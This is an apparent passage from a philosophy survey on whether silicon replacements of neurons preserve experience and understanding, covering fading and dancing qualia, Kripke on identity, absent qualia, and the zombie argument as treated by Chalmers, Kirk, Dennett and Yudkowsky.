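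Being conscious of some things doesn't guarantee accurate information about others, so Joe could be wrong about his own experience even though he, unlike Robot, is conscious. Schwitzgebel imagines that introspection takes place in a single module, which receives information from other parts of the brain about what is going on in them. Suppose Joe's module is still made of neurons, but the visual areas of his brain are now silicon and produce no experience of red. They send the module the same signal as before, so it produces the same judgement. In the same way, someone with excellent eyesight will mistake a red tree for a green one if a device in between turns the red light green.

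Schwitzgebel admits that this account of introspection is oversimplified, but it makes Joe's mistake much less mysterious. If experience depends on material, and judgements about experience depend on signals, then we should expect people to misjudge their experience when the material changes but the signals don't. This doesn't show that Joe is possible. Schwitzgebel thinks that beings made of other materials can be conscious, but for a different reason. Many intelligent species probably exist in the universe, and it would be strange luck if ours were one of the few with the right ingredients.

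*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) uses a similar replacement to argue against epiphenomenalism. If a circuit without consciousness replaced part of a brain, some experiences might disappear while the brain went on working as before. The paper argues that this seems contradictory, because people know whether they based a decision on conscious experience or on a gut feeling. But Schwitzgebel's objection applies to that knowledge too. Someone with the new circuit would still judge that she had decided consciously, because the rest of her brain would receive the signals that normally lead to that judgement.

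*Does consciousness require biology?* discusses Block's suggestion that consciousness may depend on "subcomputational" processes in living brains, which the chips might lack. It also notes his admission that these processes might turn out to be computational as well. If such a process affects the signals that neurons send, Joe's chips must reproduce the effect. If it doesn't, its absence could never lead him to say that anything was missing.

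### Neither conscious nor unconscious

Mogensen resists the argument without accepting either sudden loss or Joe's faded colours. He compares the series to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it is definitely not a bronze statue of anybody else.

Suppose that a vivid experience of a basketball game is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. In the middle of the series, there is no fact about whether Joe has the vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience, such as seeing tepid pink. Nobody in the series is definitely conscious and also wrong about what he is experiencing, so there is no case for step 6 to exclude.

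This argument faces a problem if surgeons replace only the neurons that deal with vision. It then seems that Joe would definitely have lost his sight and kept his hearing, so he would be wrong again when he praised the uniforms. To avoid this, Mogensen needs a second assumption, holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. Joe's hearing then can't continue independently, so if it is unclear whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, it is also unclear whether he hears anything.

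Both assumptions are controversial. Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, think a creature is either conscious or not, with nothing in between. Mogensen finds this hard to reconcile with evolution, which led from single cells to people by tiny steps. He is less sure of holism, and in his 2024 working paper he said he went back and forth on it. Chalmers accepts holism, so he can't easily object to that assumption. Some people reject holism because they think activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity may not be available for a person to report, so their view also gives them a reason to doubt step 6.

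In Pylyshyn's version of Searle's view, the patient still hears her own words but they no longer mean anything to her. If Mogensen is right about holism, she could not lose only her conscious understanding while matched devices kept the whole pattern going. If we doubted that she consciously understood the question, we would also have to doubt that she consciously heard or saw anything.

Some philosophers think that even vague words have exact boundaries, which nobody can discover. On their view, replacing one particular neuron ends Joe's experience. Mogensen thinks this implication need not embarrass them. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no mark, the writing fades, but the last legible sentence describes socks just as bright as the first does. Joe's experience might likewise be of bright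 uniforms until it ends, with only whatever carries the experience fading.

### Switching between two circuits

Even if the fading argument works, it shows only that Robot has experiences, which could still differ from ours. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. Chalmers gives a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia, against this possibility.

If Robot sees blue, we can divide the series into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. The surgeons copy the silicon circuit responsible for that difference and install it in Chalmers's head beside the matching neurons, with a switch between the two. He looks at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. His experience should jump between red and blue, but since both circuits send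 the same signals to the rest of his brain, he will never be startled or say that anything is odd. He could pay full attention and still notice nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the case of Joe, though Mogensen reports that Chalmers later came to think the fading argument was stronger.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, reply that someone's experience can change without their experiencing a change. They call a man CarboBob when he is using his original visual cortex and SiliBob when he is using the silicon copy. To notice a change, SiliBob has to compare the blue he sees now with the red that CarboBob saw a moment ago. But they argue that remembering a colour means rebuilding the experience with some of the same machinery that produced it. SiliBob's machinery produces blue, so he remembers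 the apple as blue and notices no change.

They support this with a more extreme switch, which destroys the whole brain and instantly replaces it with a silicon copy. The copy would be just the same if the carbon brain had never existed, so nothing in it could be a record of how red looked to the carbon brain.

This explains very well why he notices nothing. But the molecules in our neurons are always changing, and Chalmers worries that if material matters, the colours we experience might be changing all the time too. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, we could not rule this out by remembering how things looked a minute ago. Their reply also does not explain Joe's mistake, which is about what he is experiencing now.

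Aides thinks the switch might be noticeable after all. If neurons are noisy, the two circuits will drift into different states, even if each behaves in a way the other could have. Flipping between them could then produce a sequence that neither would have produced alone, like a film made by alternating frames from two slightly different recordings. The surgeons can avoid this by updating the idle circuit to match the active one's state just before each switch.

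### From colour to meaning

The patient is in Joe's position once her surgeons have replaced half the neurons she needs for understanding and her understanding has supposedly faded by about half. Perhaps "sugar" now seems to her like the name of some food or other, or its meaning has become dim, like that of a word from a language she last studied at school. Yet she still corrects her sister for calling the salt sugar, works out that a diabetic guest should not have the cake, and says "of course" when asked whether she knows what "sugar" means.

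People are wrong about what they understand far more often than they are wrong about having a headache. Many of us think we know how a zip works until we have to explain it. But these mistakes show up as soon as we try to use what we think we know. The patient can still explain sugar as well as she ever could, so ordinary overconfidence doesn't show that she could lose understanding without being able to tell.

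Could she reason with the word, correct other people's use of it and believe that she understands it, but not understand it? That depends on what a belief is. Suppose a belief is a state with the right causes and effects. Matched devices preserve those, so she still believes that sugar is sweet, that there is some in the bowl, and that her sister is offering it to her. She also believes, correctly, that "sugar" is the word for it. Someone with all these beliefs has understood the question, in a good sense of "understood". She could be wrong only about whether her grasp of it is conscious. She is then in Joe's position, and everything that Block, Schwitzgebel and Mogensen say about Joe applies to her.

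Searle thought that beliefs have to be at least potentially conscious. On that view, the patient loses her beliefs when she loses her capacity for consciousness. By the end she makes the sounds "I understand you" without believing anything, so she isn't mistaken. Schwitzgebel mentions a similar possibility for Robot. If meaningful speech requires consciousness, then Robot's remarks about its experience aren't reports, so they can't be false reports. Step 6 rules out only wildly false beliefs that rational people might have about their experience, so it doesn't exclude someone with no beliefs.

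This helps Searle with the end of the series but not with the middle. Suppose the surgeons have replaced only her Wernicke's area. She can still see the kitchen, feel the warmth of the cup and think consciously about both. She can also have a conscious belief about the word "sugar" without understanding it, just as a tourist in Germany can be sure he knows what "Ausfahrt" means when he thinks it is a town. So if she no longer understands the word, either she believes that she does, which is much the same mistake as Joe's, or she realises that she doesn't. If she realises it, Searle has to explain how she can when the organisation of her brain has not changed.

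He could say that she has no belief about whether she understands the word. But she is awake and thinking about the word, and her sister has just asked her whether she understands it. Her living neurons are doing what they did when she used to answer that question sincerely.

A third view of belief, which Vacchablogga attributes to Chalmers, is that some judgements about experience are partly made up of the experience itself. When the patient thinks "this is what it is like to understand the word", what she is thinking would then depend on what the experience is like. Assuming that she makes the same judgement after the operation as before would therefore mean assuming that her experience is the same, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. Vacchablogga suggests a weaker premise, that organisation determines whether she judges that her experience has *changed*. She would still judge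 that it hasn't, and she would be wrong if her understanding had faded.

The surgeons' work is more like going over a pencilled sentence in ink, one stroke at a time, than like rubbing it out. If they were rubbing it out, Mogensen's faint sentence might help Searle, since the patient's grasp of "sugar" could stay complete until the moment it disappeared. But when the surgeons finish, no pencil is left and the sentence is still about yellow socks. A written sentence is about socks only because people read it that way, and Searle would say the same of the patient's devices. To show that her thoughts had become like writing, though, he would need to explain why thoughts in silicon depend on a reader and thoughts in neurons do not.

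## Whether the link can be broken in thought

The case of Joe, the half-replaced man at the basketball game, concerns whether experience depends on a brain's organisation or its material. Chalmers treats the strength of that dependence as a separate question. Even if matched devices always preserve experience, this might be only a law of nature, which could have been different, or it might hold in every possible world.

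What follows from imagining a patient who talks normally and understands nothing depends on how strict the link is.

### Three kinds of link

Understanding and behaviour might go together because of what the words mean. If understanding is just an ability or a causal role, a patient who keeps that ability or role but loses her understanding is as inconceivable and impossible as a widow whose only husband is alive.

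Understanding and a certain pattern of signals in the brain may also be one thing under two names. Scientists discovered that heat is the motion of molecules. Nobody could have found this out by thinking about the word "heat", so we can conceive of heat without moving molecules, even though it is impossible. Similarly, if understanding is that pattern of signals, and the patient's devices preserve it, then she could not fail to understand, even though we can conceive of her understanding nothing.

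A law of nature might instead connect two different things, as gravity connects the mass of the Earth with the fall of an apple. Chalmers thinks that experience depends on organisation in this way. Breaking the link would then be like travelling faster than light, which we can conceive of even though the actual laws rule it out.

| What links understanding to matched devices | Is a break conceivable? | Is it metaphysically possible? | Is it naturally possible? |
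|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the words | No | No | No |
| An identity discovered by science | Yes | No | No |
| A law of nature | Yes | Yes, unless the laws hold in every possible world | No |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surgeons could produce a patient who talks normally and understands nothing only if the last row is correct. But she is conceivable in each of the last three rows, so imagining her doesn't tell us which of them is correct. Even the first row is hard to exclude, because contradictions can be hard to spot. For example, a village barber who shaves all the men who don't shave themselves, and no others, sounds ordinary, but he can't exist because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't.

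### How heat without moving molecules seems possible

Identity theorists once had an easy answer to anyone who imagined a pain without its brain state. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), they took the identity of pain with a brain state to be contingent, meaning that it holds but might not have. They found it no more puzzling than the identity of heat with molecular motion, which they also took to be contingent. Similarly, Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals but might never have invented them.

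In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) argued that this answer fails. The phrase "the inventor of bifocals" would have referred to somebody else if somebody else had invented them, but the name "Franklin" refers to the same man in every possible situation we describe. Kripke calls an expression like "Franklin" a rigid designator, and he thinks that "heat", "molecular motion" and "pain" are all rigid. If two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they do so in every possible situation, because nothing could have been distinct from itself. So if heat is molecular motion, there could not have been heat without molecular motion.

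Yet it does seem that heat might have turned out to be something else. Kripke explains this by considering how we pick heat out:

1. We pick out heat by a sensation that it gives us, which he calls *S*.
2. Molecular motion might not have given anyone that sensation. There could have been creatures who felt nothing near a fire and felt *S* near something else.
3. Those creatures might even have used the word "heat" for whatever gave them *S*.
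4. When we seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining *S* without moving molecules, and describing it wrongly.

The creatures are possible, but they are not an example of heat without molecular motion. Kripke says that God only had to make molecules move to create heat. To make that motion feel like heat, God also had to create creatures with the right sensation.

Kripke doubted that identity theorists could explain away the case of pain like this. Philosophers often use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever physical state pain might be. Suppose someone imagines C-fibres firing without any pain. By analogy with heat, an identity theorist would have to say that this person is really imagining C-fibres that fire without feeling like pain. But while heat is distinct from the sensation it causes, pain is itself a sensation, so if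 nothing feels like pain, there is no pain. The person is therefore imagining the situation that the identity theorist calls impossible.

People can feel that they understand when they do not, as when a tourist is sure that "Ausfahrt", German for "exit", is the name of a town. So if understanding is a causal role, someone who seems to imagine the whole pattern of signals without understanding may really be imagining it without the feeling that usually goes with understanding. This would be like seeming to imagine molecular motion without heat when really imagining it without the sensation of heat. But if understanding is a conscious grasp of meaning, it is like pain, and this explanation fails because removing every trace of how it seems to the patient also removes the conscious grasp.

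Kripke admitted that materialists might find some other explanation, and many now offer one based on concepts. We recognise pain by having it, but we learn about C-fibres from textbooks. Someone can master either concept without the other, so reasoning alone will not connect them. Pain and C-fibre firing therefore each seem possible without the other, even if they are the same thing. Carruthers and Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, defend this approach against Chalmers, who thinks it is bound to fail.

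Chalmers argues that if an exact physical copy of us could conceivably lack the feature of our minds that is supposed to create the illusion, then that feature has no physical explanation. If every conceivable copy would have the feature, he argues, it can't explain why we know about our experience and a copy without experience would not. A materialist can accept the second option and deny that our knowledge needs any feature that the copy lacks. That seems consistent, but it means giving up the natural idea that our knowledge of our own pain depends on something special about having it.

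### Pain without feeling

Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, argued that the link between a state's role and its feeling is stronger than a law of nature. Block and Fodor had suggested that a state might have all the causes and effects of pain and yet feel like nothing. Shoemaker replied that this was not even logically possible. Pain does more than make people wince and believe that they are injured. It also makes them believe that they are in a state that feels a certain way. An unfelt state with the same role would have to produce that belief too. His argument is roughly this:

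1. Suppose that a state without feeling could play the whole role of pain.
2. Then whether a state has a feeling makes no difference to its effects, including its effects on what people believe about themselves.
3. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to anything.
4. But we do know that our pains have a feeling.
5. So no state without feeling could play the whole role of pain.

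A brain scan would not help us tell whether a man who complains of pain feels it. Suppose the scan shows that he lacks some brain state that the rest of us have when we complain. This is evidence that he feels nothing only if we already know that our own states have a feeling. Our evidence for that comes from behaviour and introspection, and he has the same evidence about himself. Shoemaker was assuming only that we can't know about something unless it affects us. He denied that he was treating claims we cannot check as meaningless.

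Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, rejected step 2. He called the unfelt state "ersatz pain" and compared it to a mousetrap without a spring. Such a trap can catch mice, but the spring still makes a difference in a trap that has one. Similarly, the feeling of your pain may be what makes you cry out, even if something else would make a person with ersatz pain cry out. Block suggested that the feeling might be like the fluid in a hydraulic computer, which needs its fluid even though an electrical computer could do the same calculations without any. He thought Shoemaker was picturing the feeling as something like the colour of the wires in a sealed computer, which affects nothing and which nobody could discover.

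Block imagined a system that might have ersatz pain: a body with a little man in its hollow head. Lights show the man which signals are arriving from the sense organs, and an enormous table, much like Pelczar's spreadsheets, tells him which buttons to press. The body behaves exactly as yours would, even calling for aspirin when you would, but the man has no headache. The body also answers questions in English, though the man doesn't have to know any. Block remarked that the system seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings. He did not expect the example to convince anyone that unfelt pain is possible, because intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate.

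The disagreement arises from an ambiguity in step 2. It might mean that your own pain could lose its feeling and keep all its effects. This doesn't follow from step 1, but if it were true, the feeling would do nothing, and perhaps you could not know about it. Or step 2 might mean only that a different state could have the same effects without the feeling. This does follow from step 1, but it doesn't prevent your own feeling from affecting you, so it doesn't prevent you from knowing about it.

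Block has the stronger argument. The mousetrap, like Messick's thermostat, shows that a thing can have effects even if it has a substitute. Shoemaker would therefore need a version of Swobe's no-substitute claim to reach his conclusion. *Zombies explained* (2000) also argues that unconscious functional copies of people could be possible even if consciousness has effects in us. Shoemaker stood by his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, a reply to Block.

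Part of Shoemaker's worry remains. Someone with ersatz pain is as sure as you are that he feels something, so how do you know that you are not like him? Block could say that you can know something without ruling out every perfect imitation. A cook knows that she is holding a lemon even if a wax one would have fooled her. But she could check by cutting the lemon open, and nobody can check a pain in a similar way. This makes ersatz pain uncomfortable to believe in, but not contradictory.

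Functionalists can raise their own objection. *Function and Phenomenology* quotes the philosopher David Cole, who objects that anyone who simply supposes there could be such a system has already supposed that functionalism is false. The objection is fair against someone who uses the supposition to refute functionalism. Block did say that functionalism would be false if ersatz pain were possible, but in this article he was only trying to show that Shoemaker had not proved it impossible.

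### The zombie argument

Ersatz pain would refute functionalism, but not materialism, the view that the physical facts determine all the facts. To argue against materialism, Chalmers uses zombies. A zombie is an exact physical copy of a person, down to the last atom, that has no experience. Something that only copies a person's organisation is different, and *Zombies on the web* calls it a functional zombie. In full, the argument goes:

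1. A world physically just like ours but without any experience is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is metaphysically possible.
3. So such a world is metaphysically possible.
4. If materialism is true, such a world is impossible, because the physical facts by themselves guarantee that people have experiences.
5. So materialism is false.

Kripke's story about creation helps to explain step 4. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the question is whether God, after creating the whole physical universe, had to do anything more to produce consciousness. Materialists have to say no. They can't just say that the laws of nature rule out zombies, because Chalmers agrees with that.

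In support of step 1, Chalmers imagines tiny people doing the work of your neurons, passing signals to one another by phone. He asks us to agree only that it is an open question whether this system would feel anything. If it is, he sees no reason why putting the neurons back should settle the question.

Step 2 seems to conflict with the example of heat. Chalmers answers that even there we are conceiving of something possible, such as creatures who feel *S* near something other than moving molecules. He then applies this to the zombie world. If the possible world we are conceiving of is a complete physical copy of ours without experience, materialism is false. Otherwise, it must copy only what physics describes. Physics may describe what mass and charge do without describing what they are in themselves. If their inner nature helps to make us conscious, a world with the same equations but a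 different inner nature might contain no experience. Chalmers calls this view Russellian monism, after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and expects many materialists to dislike it too.

Some materialists answer with a parallel argument about anti-zombies, copies of us that are conscious purely because of the physical facts. Anti-zombies also seem conceivable, so if everything conceivable is possible, both they and zombies are possible. But they can't both be possible, because they have the same physical properties, and those properties either are enough for consciousness or aren't. Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are conceivable, and a materialist can say the same about zombies. To avoid this stand-off, "conceivable" has to mean more than that someone has looked for a contradiction and found none. A stricter meaning makes step 2 easier to accept but step 1 harder to establish.

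### Looking for a contradiction

The British philosopher Robert Kirk defended the possibility of zombies in 1974 but later tried to show that the idea makes no sense. As Sepetyi (2021) describes it in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, Kirk argues that anyone who can conceive of a zombie world should also be able to conceive of changing it in a certain way, and that the changed world is arguably incoherent.

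According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the change is to add experience to a zombie world. Physical causes already account for every movement there, so the added experience has no effects. The inhabitants are now supposed to be like us, and we attend to our experiences, remember them and compare them, as the patient might compare today's tea with yesterday's. Kirk calls this being in "epistemic contact" with experience. Comparing two things is a process in which some changes cause others. Experience without effects can't take part in such a process, so the body has to do all the comparing. The body's work is connected to the experience only in that brain processes cause the experience and share its structure. Kirk thinks this is not enough for epistemic contact. The supposition would therefore be contradictory, because the inhabitants would need epistemic contact with their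 experience to be like us but couldn't have it.

Suppose every calculation in a chess computer makes a coloured light flash in a locked room next door. The lights match the calculations perfectly, but the computer is comparing moves and has no contact with the lights. Kirk argues that a brain would likewise have no contact with experience that had no effects.

Chalmers replies that simply having an experience puts us in contact with it, a relation he calls acquaintance, so the experience doesn't have to send the brain a signal. He says little about what acquaintance is, but to find a contradiction Kirk needs to show that contact must involve causes, which Chalmers denies. A defender of zombies could also accept everything Kirk says about the changed world, where people would perhaps be out of touch with their experience and so not like us. It does not follow that the original zombie world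 was incoherent, since zombies have no experience to be in touch with. But this defender must then say that experience in our own world is more than an addition without effects.

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, argues that people who find zombies conceivable have not imagined them properly. A zombie behaves exactly as we do, so it complains about pain and puzzles over consciousness. It must also have something that works like our beliefs about our own beliefs, and Dennett calls such a zombie a "zimbo". He accuses the philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger of forgetting that zombies behave as we do when they said that zombies would be very unlikely to develop words for states of mind. Zombies, he replies, would be exactly as likely to develop such words as we were. When he tested a similar mistake on his students, they were tempted to think that a zombie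 would pull its hand off a hot stove but not be upset by memories of the pain, which might be true of a moth but not of a zimbo.

Dennett thinks that once we have imagined all this, nothing is left to take away. He compares removing consciousness to removing a person's health while leaving every bodily function intact. He thinks consciousness is "a huge complex of many different informational capacities" and, like health, not a single extra part that could go missing.

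Chalmers does not make the mistake that Dennett describes. In a passage that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quotes in *Zombies! Zombies?*, Chalmers imagines a zombie twin who writes chapter after chapter about consciousness, claims to love deep greens and purples, and argues with materialists, yet he still finds no contradiction. The comparison with health also assumes the point in dispute. Someone whose whole body works well must be healthy, because that is more or less what "healthy" means. Dennett and Chalmers disagree about whether experience follows from capacities in the same way.

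*Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* calls views like Dennett's type-A materialism, and distinguishes them from the weaker claim that consciousness is identical to some function. A materialist who makes only the weaker claim can accept that zombies are conceivable but say they are impossible, like heat without moving molecules. Dennett's warning is still useful for thinking about the patient. Someone who imagines her answering in a flat, mechanical voice has imagined her wrongly, because she would joke about sugar and wonder aloud whether she really understood it.

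Yudkowsky starts with what people say about consciousness. If you close your eyes, notice your own awareness, think "I am aware", and say it aloud, your awareness seems to have helped move your lips. Your zombie twin, which is physically identical to you but not conscious, says the same words from the same physical causes. If such a twin is possible, those causes would have produced your words even if you had not been aware of anything, and it would be a remarkable coincidence that your words are true. Yudkowsky finds it much more plausible that whatever makes us say we are conscious is the consciousness we are talking about. If that is something physical, your twin has it too, so it isn't a zombie.

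Chalmers answers that the experience itself justifies his belief that he is having a red experience, not anything the experience causes. His twin says the same thing but has no experience to justify it. Yudkowsky objects that Chalmers and his twin both wrote this answer in a book for exactly the same physical reasons, so the part of Chalmers that writes books would be right only by luck.

This is a serious problem for epiphenomenalism, but one can believe zombies are possible without being an epiphenomenalist, and Chalmers says he is not one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone might think that experience affects neurons in our world, while in a zombie world physical causes alone produce the same effects. A Russellian monist might think that experience is part of what mass and charge are in themselves. The encyclopedia says that neither view is easy to defend. Yudkowsky's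 final complaint is that a theory with so many coincidences is very improbable, but an improbable theory need not contain a contradiction.

*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* suggests how a zombie might come to talk about experience. Suppose the part of its brain that produces speech receives each colour as a sudden sense of being that colour, which it can't break down. The zombie would then report something very like the mysterious redness of red. The essay leaves open what follows from this. An epiphenomenalist can use it to explain why people would talk about experience even if experience had no effects. Yudkowsky could reply that when people talk about experiencing colours, they are talking about this way of coding them.

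### How the patient differs from a zombie

The patient is not a zombie, even if she understands nothing. A zombie has neurons with the same chemistry as an ordinary person's, whereas the patient has silicon in place of some of hers. Materialists say there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, but her operation made a large physical difference. A materialist can therefore say that zombies are impossible and that she has lost her understanding. In the same way, an exact copy of a mousetrap with a spring must have a spring, but another trap that works as well need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plenty of physicalists accept that functional copies of people might lack qualia.

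Chalmers thinks that zombies are metaphysically possible, but that under the actual laws of nature the patient's experience would survive. So the surgeons can't find out whether her experience will survive by settling whether zombies are possible.

Only some arguments against zombies also apply to the patient. If Dennett is right that consciousness is a collection of capacities, she still has it, because she still has the capacities. Kirk's argument does not apply to her, because it concerns experience that never had any effects, whereas her understanding may have had many effects before the surgeons replaced the neurons that supported it.

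Whether Yudkowsky's argument supports the patient's claim to understand depends on how we describe the cause of her words. If the cause is a pattern of signals, she says "I understand you" for the same reason as before, but if it is a chemical process in neurons, the cause is new. Yudkowsky allows that an unconscious AI could learn to imitate people's talk about consciousness, because the talk would originate with the people it imitated. The patient's devices also got their settings from someone who understood, but they do more than repeat what she used to say. They respond to each new question by affecting one another as her neurons would have.

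Identity theorists must still say which physical thing understanding is, and their usual examples, heat and water, point to different answers. Heat is the motion of molecules of any kind, so iron can be as hot as water. But the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth behaves like water and isn't water, because water has to be H<sub>2</sub>O. If understanding is like heat, the patient can keep it when silicon replaces her neurons, but if it is like water, she may have only something that behaves like understanding. Zombies would be impossible in both cases. We can't settle which comparison is right by studying healthy brains, because the pattern of signals and the chemistry always occur together in them.
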